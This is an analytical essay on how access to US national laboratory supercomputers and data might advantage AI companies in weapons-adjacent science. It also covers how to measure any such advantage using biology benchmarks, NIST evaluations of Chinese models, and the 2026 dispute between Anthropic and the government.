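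Reports differ on who pays for the machines. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, says the companies will pay for the hardware and software, Oak Ridge will host the machines, and both sides will share the computing power. That seems to fit Lux better than Discovery, which the department is buying through a competitive procurement, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). But the laboratory describes AMD as "co-investing" in Lux with the department, so taxpayers presumably cover part of the cost. It does not appear to be public how AMD and the department split that cost or who legally owns Lux.

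The division of time on Lux is clearer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs the machine for the department and gives half of the machine's time to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paid, proprietary work, whose results a company can keep private. AMD uses some of this half to develop and test its own products and offers some to new partners, public or private. The published terms don't prevent a partner from training a commercial model, and the word "proprietary" suggests that Oak Ridge expects such work.

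Whether that amounts to a subsidy depends on the price. Oak Ridge charges the department's standard rate for user facilities, which is normally meant to recover the full cost of proprietary work. A company paying full cost would gain convenience more than savings. But the laboratory doesn't say how AMD will choose its partners, so a competitor might not get the same offer.

Access to Lux would make little difference to a company like xAI. If one customer bought the entire paid half for a year and reached 40% of peak speed, it would get about 10²⁶ calculations, a fifth of the number used to train Grok 4.

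### Solstice and Equinox

Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, would be large even by company standards. It would be about the size of SpaceX's first Colossus data centre, but less than a quarter of the size of Colossus 2. Equinox will have 10,000 of the same GPUs. Argonne was due to receive it in 2026, but in its November fact sheet for the first anniversary of Genesis, the department called Lux the mission's first supercomputer, so Equinox was probably not yet in use. The announcement gave no date for Solstice.

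The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power", but does not give either side's share. It says researchers will use the machines to train new frontier and reasoning models "for open science". But sharing the computing power implies that Nvidia or Oracle also gets some of it. Oracle rents computers to AI companies, including OpenAI, and could in principle rent out any share of Solstice it receives. The parties have not said whether the agreement allows this, or who will own the machines.

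If Oracle did rent its share to OpenAI, the chips would be no more useful than the same number in any other Oracle data centre. A preferential price or early access would help OpenAI for a while, but it would not add any knowledge of metals or viruses to a model.

### Data centres on federal land

The department also wants companies to build their own data centres on its land. In July 2025 it picked Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, and it then invited developers to compete for the sites. The same month, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* cites that order as a basis for the Solstice deal.

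Developers lease laboratory land mainly to get power and save time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average demand. Land with room for a power station and fast permitting could let a new cluster start running months earlier. But a company can get the same things from a state government or a private landowner, and a lease at Oak Ridge doesn't include access to the laboratory's archive.

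### Arithmetic that AI companies seldom need

Government supercomputers are better suited to simulation than to competing in AI training. A simulation calculates how a molecule or a shock wave changes over many tiny steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors can accumulate.

Suppose a simulated piece of metal starts at 16 degrees and warms by half a degree at each step. In a common 8-bit format, the next number after 16 is 18, so the computer rounds 16.5 back down to 16 at every step. After 100 steps the metal should be at 66 degrees, but the computer still has it at 16. The 64-bit numbers that scientists normally use carry about 16 decimal digits and give the right answer. AI training tolerates rounding errors better because it adds up a huge number of small, noisy corrections, and many of the errors cancel out.

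The extra precision makes computing much slower. Lux can do 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers but only about a third of one exaflop with 64-bit numbers. Frontier is the stronger simulator, scoring more than five times as high as Lux on the 64-bit test used for the Top500 list of supercomputers. When El Capitan took first place on that list in 2024, the analyst Addison Snell said in insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) that for science, "high-precision, deterministic computing is still paramount".

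Simulations are useful to AI companies because they can produce training data without physical measurements. At Oak Ridge, a team can run thousands of simulations on Frontier, each with slightly different starting conditions, and save the results in a file system that holds more than 600 petabytes. Lux is connected to the same file system, so the team can then use Lux to train a model on those results. Discovery should be able to produce such data faster than Frontier.

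But a competitor can rent high-precision computing too. A Microsoft cloud system was fourth on the Top500 list when El Capitan took first place. Many of the programs chemists and materials scientists use are also available to anyone.

A competitor would have more trouble with simulation programs that fall under export controls. Lux accepts such programs and their data, and Oak Ridge plans to admit some that fall under the stricter rules for arms exports. A partner with permission to use such a program could generate data that its competitors can't, and might be able to train commercial models on the unclassified results if the agreement allowed it. The advantage would then come from the program and the experiments that scientists used to check it, rather than the government's computers, since the company could have run the same program on its own chips.

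### Computers next to instruments

Some data are also hard to move. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that researchers at Brookhaven trained a model of nuclear and particle physics using 300 petabytes from the laboratory's heavy-ion collider. Sending that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take about nine months. The collider made its last run in February 2026, so no one can collect more data from it. A company using a computer near the data has a practical advantage over one that has to wait for a copy, though engineers can usually shrink raw detector data a great deal before training on it.

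Argonne plans to connect Solstice and Equinox to its Advanced Photon Source, a ring more than a kilometre around that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and proteins. A fast enough model could analyse the first images from an experiment and identify where to point the beam next while the sample is still in place. An AI company is unlikely to build such a ring, but it can apply for time on one, as other outside researchers do, and so can its competitors.

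Automated laboratories, where more computing can lead directly to new measurements, are easier to copy. In October 2026 the White House announced that the department and the National Science Foundation would invest in more of them, according to Wilkinson. But OpenAI has already connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots, and Radical AI has its own robotic laboratory. A government facility would offer something different only for samples that are hard to obtain or handle, such as plutonium or dangerous pathogens, and the facilities that handle those also have the strictest rules for outsiders.

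### OpenAI and a materials start-up

Access to government computing power is the least convincing explanation of how a partnership could improve OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's models. Darío Gil told staff at Brookhaven that there is a "massive" gap between the computing power scientists could use and what the department has, Zhang reports. The companies are helping to fill that gap with the credits they have pledged to Genesis. They are therefore mostly subsidising the mission, contrary to the complaint that it subsidises them with public supercomputers.

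The complaint is more reasonable when the partner is small. The minimum purchase on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months, where a node is a group of eight GPUs. At 40% of peak speed, that provides about 10²⁵ calculations, almost two-thirds of what Venado could supply in 90 days and far more than most scientific foundation models have needed. A start-up could use 3,200 GPUs at once for 18 days without a long-term commitment, which Oak Ridge says no other system offers at that scale. If the start-up belongs to a team that won a Genesis award, it may not have to pay, since the department promised the winners supercomputer time.

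Government computing power can help a company, as it did Atomic Canyon, which trained its model at Oak Ridge. But a well-funded rival could rent a similar number of GPUs from a cloud company, perhaps on less flexible terms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which leaves a large market for everyone else, although the leaders' share may be growing.

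A materials start-up would gain most from using the machines together. It could simulate candidate alloys on Frontier, train a model on the results on Lux, and test the best alloys at a laboratory's X-ray source. Other companies can apply or pay for access to each step, but getting all three approved and working with the same data takes time and help from laboratory staff. A partner that already has that help could be a year ahead of an equally capable competitor.

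## How partners' models compare with those of competitors

If data, feedback or computing power from the national laboratories helps an AI company, its models should be better at weapons-adjacent science than their general ability predicts. Nobody appears to have published a comparison that checks this. Public test scores don't show a partnership effect, but they would probably miss a modest one, because nearly every leading American developer is a partner and no public test covers classified nuclear knowledge.

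A gap in scores between partners' models and competitors' does not prove that the partnerships caused it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already among the strongest developers when they signed their agreements, which is presumably why the laboratories wanted their models. Their models should outperform a weaker developer's in virology for the same reasons that they do in unrelated subjects such as tax law.

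### Separating partnership from general ability

A fairer comparison uses models from before the agreements to estimate how scores in a sensitive field usually rise with general ability, then predicts each newer model's score from that relationship. If partnership helps, partners' newer models should exceed their predicted scores by more than their earlier models did, and by more than competitors' models do.

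Take an exam on how metals behave under extreme pressure. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the older models fit the line

predicted exam score = 0.8 × general score − 10

and that a partner and a competitor each release one model before the partner's agreement and one after it.

| Invented numbers | General score | Predicted exam score | Actual exam score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
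| Partner, before | 60 | 38 | 40 | +2 |
| Partner, after | 80 | 54 | 61 | +7 |
| Competitor, before | 50 | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Competitor, after | 70 | 46 | 47 | +1 |

The partner's new model leads the competitor's by 14 points, 61 to 47. General ability explains 8 of those points, because the line predicts 54 for the partner's model and 46 for the competitor's. Another 3 points date from before the agreement, when the partner was 2 points above its prediction and the competitor was 1 point below. Only the remaining 3 points could come from the partnership.

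Without the competitor for comparison, the partner's improvement would appear to be 5 points. The comparison matters because all developers may be getting better at a sensitive field for reasons unrelated to the laboratories. In biology, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found recent gains mostly in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risks. A line fitted to older models could therefore underestimate every new model's score on such tasks, making every partner's agreement seem to have worked.

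A 3-point effect could also be due to chance. If the exam has 100 questions and the chance errors in the four scores are independent, the estimate has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The exam would need about 4,000 questions for a 3-point effect to stand out clearly. Giving every model the same questions and testing many models from each company would both reduce the error.

A careful researcher would also repeat the comparison in a field where the laboratories have nothing special to offer, such as contract law. If the partner's model exceeds its predicted performance by as much there, something other than the partnership probably explains the advantage.

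Timing is a harder problem. Companies usually finish most of a model's training at least a month before release, so an agreement signed in the final month can't explain the model's score. The partnerships also have no single starting date, since Anthropic and OpenAI were working with the laboratories well before they signed their memoranda. A baseline that predates this work would have to use models from early 2024 or earlier, which may do too badly on today's hard exams to support a useful prediction.

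### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virology has some of the best public data for comparing models. In 2025 SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. Much of the knowledge it tests is practical, and virologists learn it at the bench and seldom write it down.

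Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions from the expert's speciality. The experts' scores look low partly because of the multiple-response format, which SecureBio says requires a model to select every correct answer.

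The laboratories can't have contributed much to o3's result. OpenAI had finished the model before its weights went to Los Alamos in May 2025, so work on Venado could not have improved it. The AI Jam in February 2025 probably came too late to make much difference. OpenAI seems to have relied mostly on published text, its own training methods and experts it could hire to build a model that outperformed expert virologists.

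Scores on the VCT have risen since. SecureBio has tested an unreleased model that scored higher than every other model it had tried. The test can therefore still distinguish between the best models, even though the leading ones score higher than the experts.

Published scores aren't always comparable, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes every question that needs an image, leaving 107 of the 279 questions in the version Beam's developers used. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107, close to their average on the original test, but a model that reads images badly could score quite differently on the two versions. With only 107 questions, a score near 50% also has a standard error of about 5 points, more than the whole partnership effect in the invented example.

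SecureBio's public dashboard avoids some of these problems. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio tests them all with identical settings. It combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's index of general ability. A researcher could plot one index against the other, mark the date of each company's agreement, and look for partners whose models rise above the trend line afterwards. SecureBio's announcement doesn't include such an analysis. With only nine companies, several of them partners, the result would be rough, but it is probably as close to the right comparison as public data allows.

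### System cards and worn-out tests

AI companies also report on hazardous biology and chemistry in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Most of this material is hard to compare. Automatically marked question sets are much easier to compare between companies or over time than other kinds of evaluation, such as trials with human testers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three that the companies used most.

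In 2026, Anthropic judged its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

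These judgements are useful for deciding on safeguards, but they can't be compared directly with another company's scores. They also rest partly on tests that Anthropic chose. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes both human-run and automated evaluations. The newest automated one the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May.

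Many of the older tests no longer distinguish between models. Ellison and colleagues conclude this about many biology tasks, though they also find some harder ones that still do. When every leading model answers nearly everything correctly, a company that learned something valuable at Livermore can't score much higher than one that didn't. Tests of factual knowledge in molecular biology, genetics and cloning are probably closest to that point, since the leading models had approached or passed experts on them by 2025. There is more room for models to differ in chemistry, where even the best model got about a third of Scale AI's DualChem questions wrong. But DualChem is only a few months old, so there is no record of how partners' models scored on it before the companies signed their agreements.

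The laboratories have the most to offer in nuclear science, which is also the field that outsiders are least able to measure. There can't be a public exam on classified weapons physics, because the questions and answers would be secret. NNSA has tested Claude in a top-secret setting, which Anthropic believed was a first for any leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), but the findings are not public. The nearest open substitute may be the fusion exam that Los Alamos and Nvidia gave to 22 models, though it measured those models at only one point in time. To measure the effect of a partnership, the team would also have to test older models and compare all the scores with the models' general ability.

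NNSA could run the comparison itself by giving partners' models and downloaded open-weight models the same secret test on a classified network. It could then publish only how far each model's score was from its predicted score. A reviewer would have to decide whether publishing even those numbers would reveal too much.

### Chinese models as a comparison group

The companies that most resemble the partners but have no known access to the national laboratories are mostly Chinese, so the US government's evaluations of Chinese models are useful for this comparison. The testing centre at NIST has published assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese models, and estimated how many months they trail the leading American models.

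NIST bases its estimate on item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations also use for school exams. In the simplest version, each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. A computer can use thousands of right and wrong answers to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. NIST's version differs in detail but also gives each model one overall level. The lag is roughly the time since the best American models were at that level.

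By this measure, DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months when the centre tested it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was also the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed by then.

NIST's evaluation included FrontierScience, a test that combines problems from international science olympiads with open-ended, doctoral-level research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. If the national laboratories had given American companies a lead in science specifically, DeepSeek should trail by more in science than it does overall. The eight-month figure doesn't measure this, because it combines science with other subjects such as software engineering. FrontierScience scores alone would also be an imperfect test. OpenAI developed FrontierScience, so its models could have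 an edge unrelated to Los Alamos, and most of the science in it is probably the kind that any company can learn from journals.

An earlier NIST evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST tested it separately on scientific knowledge, mathematics, software engineering and cyberattacks. Kimi was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 in all four areas and still trailed the leading American models, but NIST did not describe science as an unusual weakness in its summary. This is slight evidence against a large partnership effect, though most of the Genesis agreements were not yet in place.

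The government has since focused more on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's next major model, covers cyber abilities and provides no useful information about virology or plutonium. NIST has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Since both models are newer than DeepSeek V4, the eight-month estimate may already be out of date.

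DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, so the estimate also shows roughly how long the public waits to download a model as good as the American leaders'. A partner's lead might last less than a year if it comes from better general reasoning, but should last much longer if it comes from measurements nobody else can make. Evidence of the longer-lasting kind would be an open-weight model that catches up in most of science but stays behind in one or two fields where the laboratories have unusual data. No published government evaluation appears to break down the lag finely enough to show this.

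Chinese developers are a poor comparison group in other ways. They have had more trouble getting advanced chips, and their training data and budgets differ from those of American companies. Any of these differences could affect performance in science more than in other subjects. Meta would be a closer match because it is an American company without a Genesis memorandum, but it built its chemistry dataset with Berkeley Lab, so it has had laboratory help.

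It might be better to compare partners by how much contact they have had with the laboratories. OpenAI has worked with them much more visibly than xAI, so if access matters, OpenAI's models should have exceeded their predicted performance by more than xAI's. But nobody outside the laboratories knows how much contact xAI's engineers have had.

### Four weeks without Claude, at most weeks that count

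In February 2026 Anthropic seemed about to lose its work with the national laboratories while its competitors kept theirs, which would have provided the missing comparison between a leading developer without laboratory partnerships and competitors with them. Before the dispute over military use of Claude, the model was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and Berkeley Lab was using or testing it too, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

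On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's order could have affected the national laboratories too, because contractors run nearly all of them. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude, and that the uncertainty was pushing compliance teams towards measures such as freezing new installations. FedScoop listed the Department of Energy's laboratories among the bodies that might be removing Claude.

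No public report shows that any of them did. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the Department of Energy as a defendant. The complaint describes the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, among other agencies, as having acted on the president's order, but it does not describe the Department of Energy as having done so.

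A federal judge in California blocked the president's order on 26 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The order had been in force for 27 days. By mid-April Anthropic could again do business with every part of the government except the Pentagon. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said that the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and added, "So you want Anthropic". Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

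The litigation continued, with no clear effect on the laboratories. In August the California judge permanently blocked Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of its systems. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider the 2–1 ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the ruling doesn't directly cover them, though it could complicate their work for the Pentagon.

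The order therefore kept Claude out of the laboratories for four weeks at most. A cautious contractor could have avoided it for six months, until the August ruling, but nobody has reported a case. The Department of Commerce caused a shorter interruption in June by imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Any laboratory using them would have lost access too.

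Anthropic's models show no sign of having fallen behind in these fields. The company found it harder to rule out that Mythos 5, released in June, had reached the higher danger threshold than it had for any earlier model. This is Anthropic's own judgement about risk and doesn't compare Claude with GPT or Gemini, but a company falling behind in biology would be unlikely to report such a result.

We could learn little from the dispute even with perfect data on scores. Suppose, using the invented figure from earlier, that contact with the laboratories adds 3 points a year to a model's score. Losing 27 days of contact would lower the score by about 0.2 points, and losing six months would lower it by 1.5. No existing exam could reliably detect either difference. Anthropic had also finished some of its training before the dispute began, and it could keep hiring outside experts throughout.

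### Refusals, copying and models nobody can test

Refusals can make a company's model look worse at biology than it is. If a model could correctly answer 70% of the questions but refuses half of all questions at random, it scores 35% when refusals count as wrong. SecureBio reports that two competing models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets.

As a safeguard, Fable 5 passes many biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of these questions sometimes comically broad. A tester in June 2026 who didn't know about the rerouting could have mistaken the older model's answers for Fable 5's and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had fallen behind in biology a few months after its quarrel with the government.

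Partnership could even lower a company's public test scores. A company that learns from government experts which questions are dangerous may block more of them, and its model would then do worse on tests of hazardous science even though its underlying knowledge had not changed.

Testers can avoid the problem of refusals if the developer cooperates. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied both the version of its model it expected to launch and a "railfree" version without the usual refusals. A fair comparison between companies would need a railfree version from each. Open-weight models are easier to test this way because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals out.

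Copying narrows the gap between partners' models and those of competitors. A competitor can ask a partner's model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. If laboratory physicists taught GPT to avoid a common mistake about shock waves, another company's model could learn to avoid it from GPT's answers. Competitors can also read what the laboratories publish. A comparison of scores would then understate how much the partnership had improved GPT. But it would still accurately measure OpenAI's advantage, since an improvement that competitors can quickly copy does little to put OpenAI ahead.

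Some improvements may be in models that outsiders never see. In its complaint, Anthropic describes a custom version of Claude for classified networks and a family of "Claude Gov" models built using direct feedback from national security agencies. It says these models are better at handling classified information, at important languages and at analysing cybersecurity data. None of those is weapons-adjacent science, and the company was trying to persuade a court of its value to the government. Still, Anthropic is a partner that says government feedback changed its models, and SecureBio's dashboard would not show those changes if they never reached the public version of Claude.
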